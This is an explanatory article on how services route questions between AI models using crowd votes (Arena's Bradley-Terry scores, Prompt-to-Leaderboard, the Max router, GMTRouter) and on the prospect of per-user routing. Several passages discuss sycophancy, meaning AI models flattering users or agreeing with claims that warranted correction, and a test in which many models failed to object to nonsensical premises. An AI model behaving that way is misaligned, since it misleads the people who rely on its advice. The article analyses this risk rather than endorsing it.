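# Choosing an AI model for each user from that user's votes: methods and risks

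## How votes came to decide which model answers

Some AI services offer many language models through one text box and choose which model answers each question. One way to choose is to predict which answer the person will prefer. A service can learn to predict this from votes, which are the choices people have made between earlier answers. If it stores each person's votes separately, it can choose differently for each person.

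Suppose Ana and Ben both ask such a service whether to leave a steady job and open a café. Ana has nearly always voted for the warmer of two answers, and Ben for the blunter. The service sends Ana's question to a model that tends to encourage people, and Ben's to one that tends to begin with how many new cafés fail. Neither chose a model, and neither sees the other's answer. Both may well be happier than if one model had answered everybody, but Ana may have needed the failure rate more than Ben did.

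### What a vote is

The best-known source of such votes is Arena, a public website, earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, where people compare two anonymous models. The November 2026 version of Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes the procedure, which Arena calls a battle. A visitor types a prompt, gets an answer from each model, and can keep chatting with both before voting for the answer they prefer. The site then reveals both names and draws new models for the next round. A visitor may also declare a tie or reject both answers, and nobody is paid to vote, as LMArena explained in June 2025.

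A vote is a user's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. Other services collect ratings of a single answer, such as a thumbs-up, and researchers often treat these as votes too. These ratings carry less information, because a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user would have preferred a different answer.

Arena hides the models' names so that a company's reputation does not sway the voter. Users can also pick two models by name and compare them, but according to Arena's *FAQ* those votes are used only for research, not for the public ranking. Arena pairs models only partly at random. Its rules require at least one model in each battle to be publicly available, while the other may be an unreleased model being tested under a codename. New models and high-scoring models appear more often. To keep this from distorting the ranking, Arena has given less weight to battles between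 frequently shown models since July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

Since May 2026 the ranking has also included votes from people who did not set out to compare models. In March, Arena had begun turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. Its staff found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and favoured models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena now estimates and subtracts both effects, which are unrelated to which answer was better.

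### From votes to scores

A single vote says little about a model. To get a ranking from millions of them, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each AI model a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one beats the other:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score B − score A)))

If model A has a score of 0.5 and model B has a score of 1.2, the difference is 0.7. B's chance of winning is then 1/(1 + exp(−0.7)), or about 0.67, so B should win about two battles out of three. If the scores are equal, each model's chance is one half. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these predictions, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

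To find the scores, a computer works backwards from the recorded votes, searching for the scores that would have made those votes most probable. If there are only two models and B won 67 of 100 battles against A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 67/33, or about 0.71. With hundreds of models, the computer fits all the scores together, and they can be used to predict results even for pairs that have never met. For example, if a third model, C, has never met A but has a score of 1.9, it should beat B two times in three and A four times in five.

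Arena's first leaderboard, presented in *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), covered one week of votes and used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. Elo adjusts two players' ratings after each game, so the order of the games affects the outcome. That suits chess players, who improve and decline, better than it suits a fixed version of a language model. In December 2023, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, announced the change to the Bradley-Terry model in a post, *Chatbot Arena* (LMSYS, 2023). This model uses all the votes at once and ignores their order.

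The published scores still look like chess ratings because Arena multiplies each score by 400 and adds 1,000, so they can't be used directly in the formula above. On November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527, Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520, and the fifteenth-place model at 1,493. The seven-point lead of first over second means a predicted win rate of about 51% at most, and the lead of first over fifteenth means about 55% at most. Each score also has a margin of error, so since November 2025 Arena has shown, beside each model's rank, the best and worst ranks that the margins allow.

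Near-ties of this kind can have two causes. Each voter may find the two models about equally good, or half the voters may be like Ana and always choose the warm model while the other half are like Ben and always choose the blunt one. The Bradley-Terry model cannot distinguish these cases because its formula does not include who is voting. In the second case, each model wins half its battles, so both get the same score and the predicted chance for every voter is 50%. A separate prediction for each person would have been right every time. The case for personal rankings depends on how much such disagreement is hidden in the public scores.

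### Routers, and three ways to personalise an answer

A leaderboard helps people choose an AI model themselves, whereas a router is a program that chooses which of several models answers each prompt. It estimates how good each model's answer would be or how much the user would like it, sometimes weighs that against price and speed, and sends the prompt to the model that comes out best. Arena runs a router called Max, which it built using more than five million votes. Users usually get only one answer, so they cannot easily notice that another model would have told them something else.

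"Personalised AI" can refer to any of three arrangements, and Ana and Ben's question shows where they part.

In prompt-based routing, the router chooses a model based on the user's question and everyone's votes. If voters generally prefer a certain model on questions about small businesses, that model answers such questions for both Ana and Ben. Ana gets a different model only when she asks a different question. Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which Arena's *How It Works* lists among the company's research projects, is an example of this method.

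Vote-based routing chooses a model for each user based on that user's past votes or ratings. In the opening example, it sends the same words from two people to two different models. A few research groups have built routers like this. Ana's votes change only which model in the pool answers her and leave the models themselves unchanged.

The third arrangement needs no router. One model answers everybody, but it receives a user profile along with the prompt. The profile is stored text about the person, such as "Ana likes encouragement and is thinking of leaving her job." The model then writes a different answer for Ana than it would for Ben.

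A service can combine all three, and to the user they may look the same. A profile can lead a model to tell Ana things it would tell nobody else, while a router can only select a model that already behaves in a certain way, so its effect depends on how much the models in the pool differ. Most experiments on flattery and undue agreement have studied single models that adapt to a user. Their findings apply to vote-based routing only by analogy, and may overstate or understate its effect.

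The models in a pool can differ a great deal. In March 2026, Peter Gostev wrote on Arena's blog about BullshitBench, a test that gives models questions built on nonsensical premises and records whether they object or answer as if the premise made sense. Across more than 80 models, the share of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%. A router that could choose models from either end of that range could greatly change how often a user hears an objection, without anyone retraining or instructing a model. The test did not involve a router, so it shows only that such an effect is possible.

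### When agreement is a fault

The danger is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Agreement is sycophantic only when the situation calls for one of these. If Ben writes that most of a café's costs are fixed, and he is right about the café he has in mind, a model that agrees with him is accurate. A model that raised objections just to appear independent would serve him worse.

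We therefore learn little from counting how often a model agrees. For example, users might put 100 claims to each of two models, 60 of them sound and 40 in need of correction. One model endorses all 60 sound claims and 10 of the faulty ones. The other endorses 30 sound claims and all 40 faulty ones. Both agree 70% of the time, but they differ in their inappropriate agreement rate, the share of answers that endorse, or fail to challenge, a user's claim that warranted correction. Over the 40 faulty claims, this rate is 25% for the first model and 100% for the second. To measure it, somebody has to decide which claims warranted correction, which is simple for arithmetic but hard for a plan to open a café.

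Warmth also differs from sycophancy. A kind answer can still give Ana the failure rate, and a blunt one can flatter Ben by confirming his low opinion of his boss. A vote records only which answer won, so when Ana picks a warm answer over a blunt one, she may be choosing its tone or its advice to go ahead. If the warm answers she has seen were usually also approving, her votes alone won't show which she wanted, and a router that predicts her next vote will give her both.

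### Arena's plan for personal leaderboards

A personal leaderboard is a ranking of models computed for one person instead of all users. It is a smaller step than a router because the person still chooses the model, but both need a record of each person's votes. Arena began in 2023 as a project of students and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and for its first two years it had no accounts to link votes to. In spring 2025 its founders announced that they were forming a company and rebuilding the site, and LMArena promised new features "like login, chat history, and personal leaderboards". That May, Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) discussed what it would take to build personal leaderboards. They did so in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm a16z, an investor in the company.

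Arena has added login and chat history. A help page from April 2026 lists the benefits of an account as access to more of Arena's modes, higher usage limits and saved chats, but does not mention a personal ranking. The *Leaderboard Changelog*, which runs from July 2025 to late October 2026 and records changes as small as renaming one model, has no entry for personal leaderboards. Arena's *Product Changelog* has none either between May and October 2026, and the company had not announced the feature on its blog by November 24. Arena may have tried it on a few users or may still intend to build it, but there is no public sign that it has released personal leaderboards.

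Arena has plenty of users, so their number is not the obstacle. The company had more than 5 million users a month in January 2026, when it shortened its name from LMArena. By the end of June, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, put monthly visitors at over 10 million in *$100M in eight months*. He also reported more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes to date, across every kind of task on the site. The text leaderboard alone used 9,241,799 votes about 427 models in late November. The company earns its money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and its revenue had reached a rate of $100 million a year by June.

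Users cast roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations. The 427 models on the text leaderboard form 90,951 possible pairs, and a person who has voted 50 times has seen at most 100 of the models, most of them probably once. If Arena fitted the Bradley-Terry model to those 50 votes alone, it could not estimate scores for the at least 327 models that person had never seen, and the margins of error on the others would be enormous.

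Meanwhile, Arena has divided its rankings by subject. In November 2025 it added eight leaderboards for occupational fields, including law, medicine and software, and another for the 5.5% of prompts it classed as expert-level. In August 2026 it also divided its leaderboard for AI agents (models that carry out longer tasks with tools) by kind of task. Ana and Ben can now look up which model people prefer for business questions, but both will see the same result because the rankings aren't personalized.

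## Choosing a model by what the person asks

A site that divides its leaderboard by subject soon has too few votes for each one. In early 2025, questions about SQL, the standard language for querying databases, made up only 0.6% of the prompts on Arena. A stable ranking for SQL alone takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have needed around a million votes across all subjects to produce one. A narrower subject, such as joining two SQL tables, would take even more. A person's question about a particular café could never have its own leaderboard, because hardly anybody else will type the same words.

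Frick, Chen, Angelopoulos and colleagues at Berkeley gave these figures in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) and proposed a way around the shortage. Their method, P2L, takes a prompt and predicts a complete leaderboard for it, even if nobody has typed that prompt before.

### A leaderboard for one prompt

P2L keeps the Bradley-Terry model but gives each AI model a separate score for every prompt. If each model's score stayed the same from prompt to prompt, the result would be Arena's ordinary leaderboard.

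The scores come from a language model whose last layer has been replaced. That layer normally produces one number for each word or word fragment that could come next. Frick and colleagues replaced it with one that produces a number for each candidate AI model. With 130 candidates, the altered model takes in "Should I leave my job and open a café?" and returns 130 scores instead of an answer. It uses only the question, so a router can choose a candidate before any of them starts to answer.

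The new layer starts out with random numbers, and votes have to give them meaning. The team trained P2L on up to 1.5 million Arena votes, going through them once. For each vote, P2L predicts the chance of each result from the prompt and the names of the two models. It then incurs a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the chance it gave to the result that actually occurred. The training loss is the average penalty over all N votes:

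loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(recorded result of vote i, given prompt i and the two models)

If P2L gives model B a 0.67 chance of winning, the loss is 0.40 when B wins and 1.11 when A wins. After each batch of votes, the training program adjusts the whole network slightly to lower the loss.

Each vote compares two of the 130 models on one prompt. The 130 models form 8,385 pairs, so 1.5 million votes average fewer than 180 per pair across all subjects. P2L can still score every model on every prompt because it uses one network for all models and prompts. A vote on one question about small businesses also shifts the scores for other questions that the network represents similarly.

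The plain Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent ties or votes that reject both answers, so the team built a second version that predicts all four outcomes. It includes an imaginary bad model whose score is always zero. The lower the two real models score, the higher the predicted chance that voters will reject both. A high score in this version means that voters tend to find a model's answers good enough, as well as better than a rival's.

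Frick and colleagues tested P2L's predictions on 41,507 comparisons kept out of training. The ordinary leaderboard predicted votes better than a predictor that gives every outcome the same probability. The best version of P2L improved on the leaderboard by several times that amount by taking the question into account. Predictions also improved with more votes and larger networks.

### From past prompts to a personal leaderboard

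P2L has to combine its scores for many prompts to find which model suits one person overall. Suppose Ana has asked three questions, and the service has only two models.

| Ana's prompt | A's score minus B's | Chance that A wins | Chance that the better model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1.0 | 0.73 | 0.73 (A) |
| Second | +0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 (A) |
| Third | −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.88 (B) |
| Average | −0.17 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

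Model A is the better choice on two of the three prompts, but it would lose so heavily on the third that its average win rate is only 0.49. Ana's personal leaderboard should therefore put B very slightly ahead.

P2L gets this ranking by fitting a new Bradley-Terry model to its own predictions. For each past prompt and each pair of models, let w be the chance that B beats A according to P2L's scores for that prompt. Let p be the chance according to a single set of scores that has to serve for all of Ana's prompts. The computer searches for the set of scores that minimises the average, over prompts and pairs, of

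−[w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)]

This is the training loss again, with predicted win rates in place of recorded votes. In the example, the best fit puts A's score 0.04 below B's, which corresponds to a win rate of 0.49 for A. Ana doesn't have to vote, since P2L needs only her prompts.

Averaging the scores themselves is simpler but can produce the wrong ranking. If the three differences were +1.0, +1.0 and −2.5, A would win 51% of the time, yet its average score would be 0.17 below B's. One lopsided prompt can greatly lower a model's average score, but its effect on the average win rate is limited because the chance of winning a vote can't fall below zero. Frick and colleagues describe score averaging in an appendix and note that the resulting scores have no simple relationship to win rates.

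The team then tested how many prompts the better method needs. They used actual votes to rank the models in two large categories of Arena prompts, Chinese and mathematics. For each category, they combined P2L's scores over increasingly large random samples of prompts and measured how far the resulting predictions were from that ranking. With 100 to 250 prompts, P2L came nearly as close as a ranking fitted to a separate set of real votes on the category. A ranking fitted to votes needs thousands of votes to become stable.

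These numbers look promising for personal leaderboards. At Arena's average of one vote for every eight or nine conversations, someone who has typed 100 to 250 prompts will typically have voted no more than 12 to 30 times. However, the experiment covered only two subject areas, not individual users, and it measured success by agreement with the overall preferences of all voters on those prompts. It did not test whether a ranking computed from Ana's prompts would predict her own votes.

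### Routing within a cost limit

A router can pick the model with the highest score on each of Ana's prompts, so it doesn't need one ranking for all of them. In the example it would choose A twice and then B, and its choice would beat the other model 74% of the time on average, compared with 51% if the service always used B. The router has this advantage only because the better model changes from prompt to prompt, so it would gain nothing in a pool where one model was best at everything.

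Better models often cost more, so Frick and colleagues added a cost limit. The rule assumes that each model m has a known average cost per answer, c(m), and that the operator sets a limit C. The router may choose at random between models, giving each a probability π(m). For each prompt it solves this problem:

maximise Σ π(m) × W(m, a) × q(a), summed over all models m and opponents a

subject to Σ π(m) × c(m) ≤ C, Σ π(m) = 1, and every π(m) ≥ 0

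Here W(m, a) is the predicted chance that m beats model a on this prompt, and q(a) is the share of comparisons in which a is the opponent. The operator chooses the opponents, which could be the single best model or an even mix of all of them. The problem is a linear programme, meaning that the goal and the limits are all sums of the unknown probabilities multiplied by fixed numbers, and standard software can solve it quickly. The operator could add a limit on sycophancy to the rule in the same way.

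Suppose an answer from A costs 1 cent, one from B costs 3 cents, and the limit is 2 cents. The router sends Ana's first two prompts to A, which is both better and cheaper. On the third prompt, B is much better but costs more than the limit, so the router picks each model half the time, for an average cost of 2 cents. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so the money saved on the first two prompts can't be spent on the third. If the limit applied to the average over all three, the router could choose B for the third prompt every time and spend 1.67 cents per answer. A router with one cost limit never needs to mix more than two models on a prompt, however many are available.

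An operator might want the router to win as often as possible against a given set of opponents, or to rank as high as possible on the leaderboard, as if it were one of the models. Frick and colleagues proved that the same linear programme achieves both aims. The router's leaderboard score is the one score that would produce its overall win rate against those opponents, and a higher win rate always means a higher score. Operators can use the same calculation to estimate a router's rank before releasing it.

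The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct for every prompt, which rules out circular preferences. Voters' combined preferences can be circular even if each voter is consistent. Suppose that, for a certain kind of question, a third of voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this pattern, and the best fit gives all three models the same score. It therefore predicts a 50% split for every pair, although the true split is 67% to 33%.

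In that case no model is best against every opponent. B would be the right choice against C, C against A, and A against B, but the fitted scores give the router no basis for choosing among them. The model most likely to beat particular opponents can then differ from the one that would place highest on the leaderboard. Frick and colleagues note that their theorem does not hold when there is any such circle.

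### Tests with voters and with known answers

From January 19 to 27, 2025, the team ran four P2L routers on Arena as if each were a single model. The routers had between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and could choose from 34 models. With no cost limit, they always picked the model with the highest predicted score. Visitors cast 8,616 votes comparing the routers with public models. All four routers scored higher than the best single model in the pool, Google's Gemini-exp-1206, which scored 1364. The best router scored 1389 and took first place on the leaderboard.

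Those scores are now out of date, as Arena's leading model had 1,527 points in November 2026. The 25-point lead is more informative. It means voters would have preferred the router to Gemini-exp-1206 in at most about 54% of battles. The team also compared scores in the weakest category, where the best router led the best single model by 51 points. A router can avoid sending a model the prompts that model handles badly, so the router is less likely to do very poorly in one subject. The largest router sent many mathematics prompts to OpenAI's o1, for example, and many creative ones to Gemini-exp-1206.

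Larger networks generally made better routers, but the best router had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the team could not explain why it beat the larger ones. Chance may be part of the reason. If the four routers shared the votes equally, each took part in about 2,150 comparisons, so the margin of error is roughly 15 points either way. That is too wide to rank routers with close scores, though the best router's 25-point lead is larger than the margin.

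In a second experiment, the team tested the cost limit by letting the largest router choose among seven models under five limits, from about 0.2 to 1.2 cents per answer, and without a limit. They estimated each model's cost from its price and the average length of its answers on Arena. The router scored higher than single models of similar cost, both overall and on creative writing.

Arena's voters supplied the training data for the routers and also judged them. The live test therefore shows that P2L predicts votes well, but not that its answers are more often correct. To check correctness, Frick and colleagues used LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with answers a program can verify, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. The largest router scored 59.3%, and the best of the 14 single models in the comparison, the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored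 59.2%, a difference of about one question in a thousand. On the reasoning questions alone, the router trailed by 50.0% to 54.7%. The 1.5-billion-parameter router that had won the vote on Arena scored 58.4% overall, below both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the table.

Even so, matching the best model was an achievement. The team counted the November 2024 version of ChatGPT-4o among the top models in the pool for the live test, but it scored only 49.4% on LiveBench, about ten points below P2L. Votes on questions with right answers must therefore carry some information about which models get them right. They were enough for the router to match the most accurate model, but its 25-point lead in votes did not carry over to accuracy.

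Other researchers later built *RouterArena* (2025), a test of routers that doesn't use votes. It has about 8,000 questions in nine domains and three levels of difficulty. It measures how often each router's answers are correct, what they cost and how much delay the routing adds. It also records whether the router picks the cheapest model that answers correctly and whether small changes to a question alter its choice. This kind of test needs questions with known answers, so it can't be used to check whether Ana got good advice about her café.

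### Arena's router, Max

Early in 2026, Arena added prompt-based routing to its own product with Max, which drew on over three times as many votes as P2L. In its launch post, Arena says Max sends each prompt to the model most capable of handling it, but does not explain how it trained the router. Max was probably developed from P2L, because the version Arena first entered in battles was codenamed theta-hat, the name of the symbol for P2L's estimated scores.

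Theta-hat scored 1500 and ranked first on Arena's leaderboard, both overall and in every major category, including coding, mathematics and expert questions. A faster version, arcstride, scored 1495, and its answers began to appear more than 16 seconds sooner than those of the next-best model. The five-point difference corresponds to less than one percentage point in predicted win rate. Arena had tried six versions with different balances of speed and score in December 2025, and made a faster one the default in its one-model chat. It also tested Max on benchmarks with fixed questions, where Max matched the top models. A year earlier, P2L had also led in votes but only matched them on LiveBench.

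The first release of Max handled only text and could not accept files, according to a help page from Arena (2026). On May 5, 2026, Arena extended Max to web search, questions about images, image generation and editing, and web page design. Arena's post about this version shows that the mix of models Max uses varies by task. Text prompts go to a varied mix, while search prompts go mostly to a few models that are both strong and fast. For questions about images, Max sent 62% of prompts to a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chat model. Arena credits the other 38% with a gain of 12 points, which put Max 3 points above the best single model at the time.

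Some of these choices depend more on speed than on quality. For web pages, Max used versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 more than their scores alone would suggest, largely because they finished sooner. In image editing, Max came second to OpenAI's GPT Image 2. For tasks involving several images, Arena had weighted speed more heavily, and Max was 22 seconds faster than GPT Image 2.

Arena compared Max only with the models Max could choose from when Arena last trained and tested it. That set goes out of date quickly. Arena added at least four models to the text leaderboard in October 2026 alone. A network like P2L's has one output for each model it covers, so it can't send a prompt to a new model until someone adds an output and trains it on votes about that model. Arena updates Max periodically to add new models.

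The latest version, dated October 12, 2026, routes tasks for AI agents. Arena reports that it matches the leading models in Agent Arena, the site's leaderboard for agents, at 37% lower cost. Besides votes, Agent Arena counts signs such as whether people download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. To do well there, a router has to produce results that people keep, which is a different test from winning a comparison between two answers.

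Software developers can also use an early version of Max in their own products, through a mode called "auto". Arena's *Research Preview* warns that this version does not perform equally well on all tasks. Arena's *Routing Modes* explains that, by default, auto picks a model for the first message and keeps it for the rest of the session. If Ana asks for help with a menu's layout and then asks whether to leave her job, the model chosen for the menu question answers both. Developers can instead have auto choose a model for every message. The service also returns the name of the chosen model, so a developer could show Ana which model answered her.

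### The crowd's taste

Like any prompt-based method, P2L ignores who is asking. If 70% of voters prefer an encouraging model on questions about leaving a job, the router will choose that model for Ben, although he would have preferred the blunt one. More votes from other people would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not improve the choice for him.

The personal leaderboard has the same limit. Frick and colleagues present it as a way to find the best model for an individual from that person's prompt history. It is personal only in that it reflects what each person asks, so Ana and Ben would get the same leaderboard if their histories were identical. Ben's leaderboard shows which models the crowd prefers on questions like his, and he might still dislike the one at the top.

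Because a prompt-based router uses the same scores for everyone, it can't detect that Ana tends to vote for approving answers and then give her more of them. But it does reproduce patterns in the votes as a whole. If voters in general reward flattery on questions about personal plans, the router will choose flattering models more often on those questions for every user, including people who have never voted for a flattering answer.

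Ben can still influence the choice through his wording. If he adds "give me the failure rates and skip the encouragement" to his prompt, P2L will score the models by what voters preferred on similarly worded requests. This works only for tastes he is aware of and writes down each time. To account for his other tastes, a router would need a record of his own votes.

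## Learning one person's taste from their votes

A record of Ben's votes helps a router only if his taste differs from the crowd's and the difference shows in the few votes he is likely to cast. Researchers can check both points with a set of votes that the Arena team published in 2023, because it gives every voter an anonymous number. Some Arena data do not identify voters, including the votes behind *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), so that study treats each vote as a separate user.

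### Personal rankings for 115 voters

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used the 2023 data to rank 20 models separately for each of the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times. These users averaged 59 votes each, and the most active had about 380. The team compared each personal ranking with the overall one, leaving out models the person had never seen. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

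When the team fitted the Bradley-Terry model to each person's votes, the average correlation with the overall ranking was only 0.04. The correlation was below 0.1 for 66 of the 115 people. When they used Elo ratings on the same votes, the average was 0.43.

In this version of Elo, every model starts with 1,000 points, and after each vote the winner takes points from the loser:

winner's new rating = old rating + 32 × (1 − E)

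E = 1 / (1 + 10^((loser's rating − winner's rating)/400))

E is the winner's chance of winning, as estimated before the vote. If both models have 1,000 points, E is 0.5 and the winner gains 16 points. If the winner was 100 points ahead, E is 0.64 and it gains 11.5.

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users and misleading for many. They suggest that the gap between the two methods arises because the Bradley-Terry model picks up individual preferences that Elo averages away. If so, Ben's personal leaderboard would probably look nothing like Arena's public one.

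### Taste or noise

Ben's 59 votes provide little information about his preferences among 20 models. Each vote compares two models, so each model gets about six battles. The standard error of a win rate near one half is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / 6), or about 0.2. A model that Ben would prefer 70% of the time still has a one-in-four chance of winning no more than three of its six battles. For someone with 25 votes, the standard error is about 0.32. Ben would have to vote 1,000 times to reduce the standard error to 0.05.

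This noise lowers the correlations even if everybody has the same taste. Suppose the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 0.2, about the same as the noise. About half the variance in Ben's observed win rates is then noise, and their correlation with the true rates is √0.5, or about 0.7. The Elo result of 0.43 should then be compared with 0.7 rather than 1.

The Bradley-Terry result of 0.04 is lower than this noise alone would produce. But if people's tastes were unrelated to the crowd's, Elo should also have given a result near zero, because it used the same votes. With plenty of votes, the two methods should give nearly the same results. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes Elo as a rescaled Bradley-Terry model that gives recent votes more weight.

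Ben's Elo ratings depend only on his own votes, so Elo cannot pull his ranking towards the overall one, contrary to what Gârbacea and colleagues suggest. His ratings do stay close to 1,000 when he has voted little, but that is because every model starts at 1,000, whether it is good or bad.

A likelier explanation is that the Bradley-Terry method is unreliable with so few votes. If an AI model wins six battles out of six against opponents rated 1,000, Elo raises its score to about 1,086. Bradley-Terry has no best-fitting score for that model, because a higher score always fits the votes better. The computer stops at some very large number unless the researcher adds a rule to limit the score. A model that won its only battle can therefore rank above one that won nine out of ten. Such accidents may make the method look more sensitive to individuals.

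The paper includes confidence intervals and significance tests. The intervals, 0.39 to 0.48 for Elo and −0.01 to 0.10 for Bradley-Terry, show that the two averages would change little with a different sample of people, but not whether any one person's ranking would stay the same if that person voted again.

A split-half test would help to show whether a person has a distinct taste or differs from other people only by chance. The researcher divides each person's votes at random into two halves, ranks the models from each half, and correlates the two rankings. If a person has a distinct taste, their two rankings will agree better with each other than with a ranking from half of another person's votes. If people differ only by chance, the two rankings will show no such difference.

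Xie, Sun and colleagues (2025) report such a test in *GMTRouter* for ten Arena users with at least 50 records each. The average correlation was 0.79 between two halves of one person's votes and 0.52 between different people. At least nine of the eleven voters in their later experiments are also among the 115, so the two papers' very different results come partly from the same people.

The 0.52 is itself too low because of noise. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how stable language models' answers are, uses the standard correction:

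observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one ranking × reliability of the other)

If the comparisons between people used half of each person's votes, the reliability is 0.79 and the true correlation is 0.52/0.79, or 0.66. If they used all the votes, the reliability is 2 × 0.79/(1 + 0.79), or 0.88, and the true correlation is 0.59. If two people share only the crowd's taste, each person's correlation with that taste is the square root of the true correlation between them, or about 0.8 in either case. Ten unusually active voters can't represent everybody, but the people in this group mostly agreed about the models, and their differences persisted across both halves of their votes.

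Some of those differences may come from what people ask. Someone who always asks for code will consistently favour models that write good code, even if everybody else would vote the same way on those prompts. Prompt-based routing can already account for differences of this kind. Xie and colleagues sorted their ten users into three groups with similar prompts, and the average correlation was 0.57 within a group and 0.44 between groups. The correlation within a group is still well below the 0.79 within one person, though three groups are a crude way to match people's questions.

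Gârbacea and colleagues also found evidence that personal rankings are more than noise. They described each user by the topics of their prompts (10 numbers) and their writing style (768 numbers). They trained a network on 97 users to predict personal scores from this description, then tested it on the other 18. Compared with predicting the average scores for everyone, the network reduced the error by 35% for Elo scores (from 0.688 to 0.450 on a standardised scale) and by 12% for Bradley-Terry scores (from 0.510 to 0.450).

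Random noise in votes can't be predicted from a person's writing, so the network's success supports the team's view. But the team also used the 18 test users to choose the network's design, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new people. And since the network takes only prompts as input, its success is better evidence for routing by what people write than for routing by how they vote.

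### Borrowing from other voters

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) addresses disagreement among voters with a single ranking designed to represent different groups. A vote-based router has to choose a model for Ana alone, but she has cast too few votes to base the choice only on them. The router can also use other people's votes, and there are several ways to decide how much weight to give them.

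The simplest is shrinkage, which starts from the crowd's result and moves towards Ana's own as her votes accumulate:

estimate = crowd's rate + w × (Ana's rate − crowd's rate), where w = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of battles Ana has judged for that model, and k is the variance of a single battle's result divided by the variance in people's true rates of preferring the model. Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles with the crowd and has won five out of six with Ana. If people's true rates have a standard deviation of 0.1, k is about 0.25/0.01, or 25. The weight w is then 6/31, and the estimate rises only from 0.60 to 0.65. If she still preferred the model 83% of the time after 60 battles, the estimate would be 0.76.

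Shrinkage keeps a single lucky win from putting a model at the top of Ana's leaderboard. But it gives no information about how she would judge the many models she has never seen, because their estimates stay at the crowd's average.

Low-rank factors can fill this gap. The method assumes that a few features of the models explain most of the differences between people. With one factor, the score is

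Ana's score for model m = crowd's score for m + a × f(m)

where f(m) describes the model and a describes Ana. Suppose the factor is encouragement, with f at +1 for a warm model and −1 for a blunt one that the crowd likes equally. If a is 0.5 for Ana, the two scores differ by 1 and she should prefer the warm model 73% of the time. If it is −0.5 for Ben, he should prefer it 27% of the time.

The router has to learn just one number about Ana, and any vote between a warm and a blunt model helps. It learns f from everybody's votes, so it can predict her reaction to a model she has never seen. It finds whatever numbers best explain the votes, without being set to look for encouragement, and these numbers may not match any quality with a name. *MoF* (2026) uses a related idea to personalise language models, though not to choose between them. It picks a few shared components for each user based on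 that user's history and takes a weighted sum of their outputs.

Both methods can work from who voted for which model, without the text. A graph network can also use the prompts and answers. It stores the data as nodes joined by links, and each node has a list of numbers. In each round of calculation, the network updates every node's list using its neighbours' lists, and trained weights determine how much each kind of neighbour counts. After a few rounds, Ana's node includes information from her past conversations. GMTRouter, by Xie and colleagues, and PersonalizedRouter, by a partly overlapping group, both use this method.

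### GMTRouter

Suppose Ana asks about her café, receives an answer from model A, and rates it. GMTRouter creates one node for the question and one for the answer, and attaches her rating to the answer's node. It links these two nodes, Ana's node, and model A's node to a fifth node for this turn of the conversation. If she asks a follow-up question, GMTRouter links this turn's node to the next turn's node.

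A small language model converts the text of questions, answers and AI model descriptions into the nodes' starting numbers. The descriptions usually cover each model's size, price and strengths. Every user's node starts with zeros. The rounds of calculation then carry information from the questions, answers, ratings and models through the turn nodes to Ana's node, so her numbers come to differ from Ben's.

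When Ana types a new question, a second part of the network combines her list with the question and each model's list to score each model. The router picks the model with the highest score. In training, the network receives ten past interactions for each user and predicts ratings outside that sample. Training adjusts only weights that are shared by all users.

GMTRouter can handle new users without retraining. A new user's node starts with zeros, like everyone else's, and the network fills it in from the first rated answers. In two of the experiments, performance stopped improving after about ten rated answers. An Arena vote covers two answers, so ten ratings would take five votes, or around 40 conversations at the site's usual rate of voting.

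Xie and colleagues compared GMTRouter with four alternatives. The strongest was usually GraphRouter, a graph network that ignores who is asking. They also tested GMTRouter with Ana's list replaced by zeros during prediction. The table shows how often each method identified the preferred model.

| Questions | Users | GraphRouter | GMTRouter | GMTRouter without the user's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
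| Arena prompts | 11 real people | 77.1% | 77.4% | 77.1% |
| MT-Bench (conversations) | 10 simulated | 56.8% | 78.4% | 56.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 simulated | 71.7% | 77.3% | 72.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 5 simulated | 69.9% | 77.1% | 70.1% |

The gains are large only for simulated users. On real votes, information about the user raises accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction across the 412 entries in the test set. The margin of error on that accuracy is about four points either way. Another variant, with a simpler scoring step, scored 77.7% on Arena, slightly better than the full system.

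Each simulated user is a formula that adds up an answer's quality, cost, length and number of rare words, using weights the team chose by hand. The five MMLU users differ only in the weight they give to cost. The simulated users never change their preferences or vote by mistake, and the experiments offer only two models, one expensive and one cheap. If a user always prefers the cheaper model unless its quality is much worse, ten ratings can easily be enough to reveal that preference.

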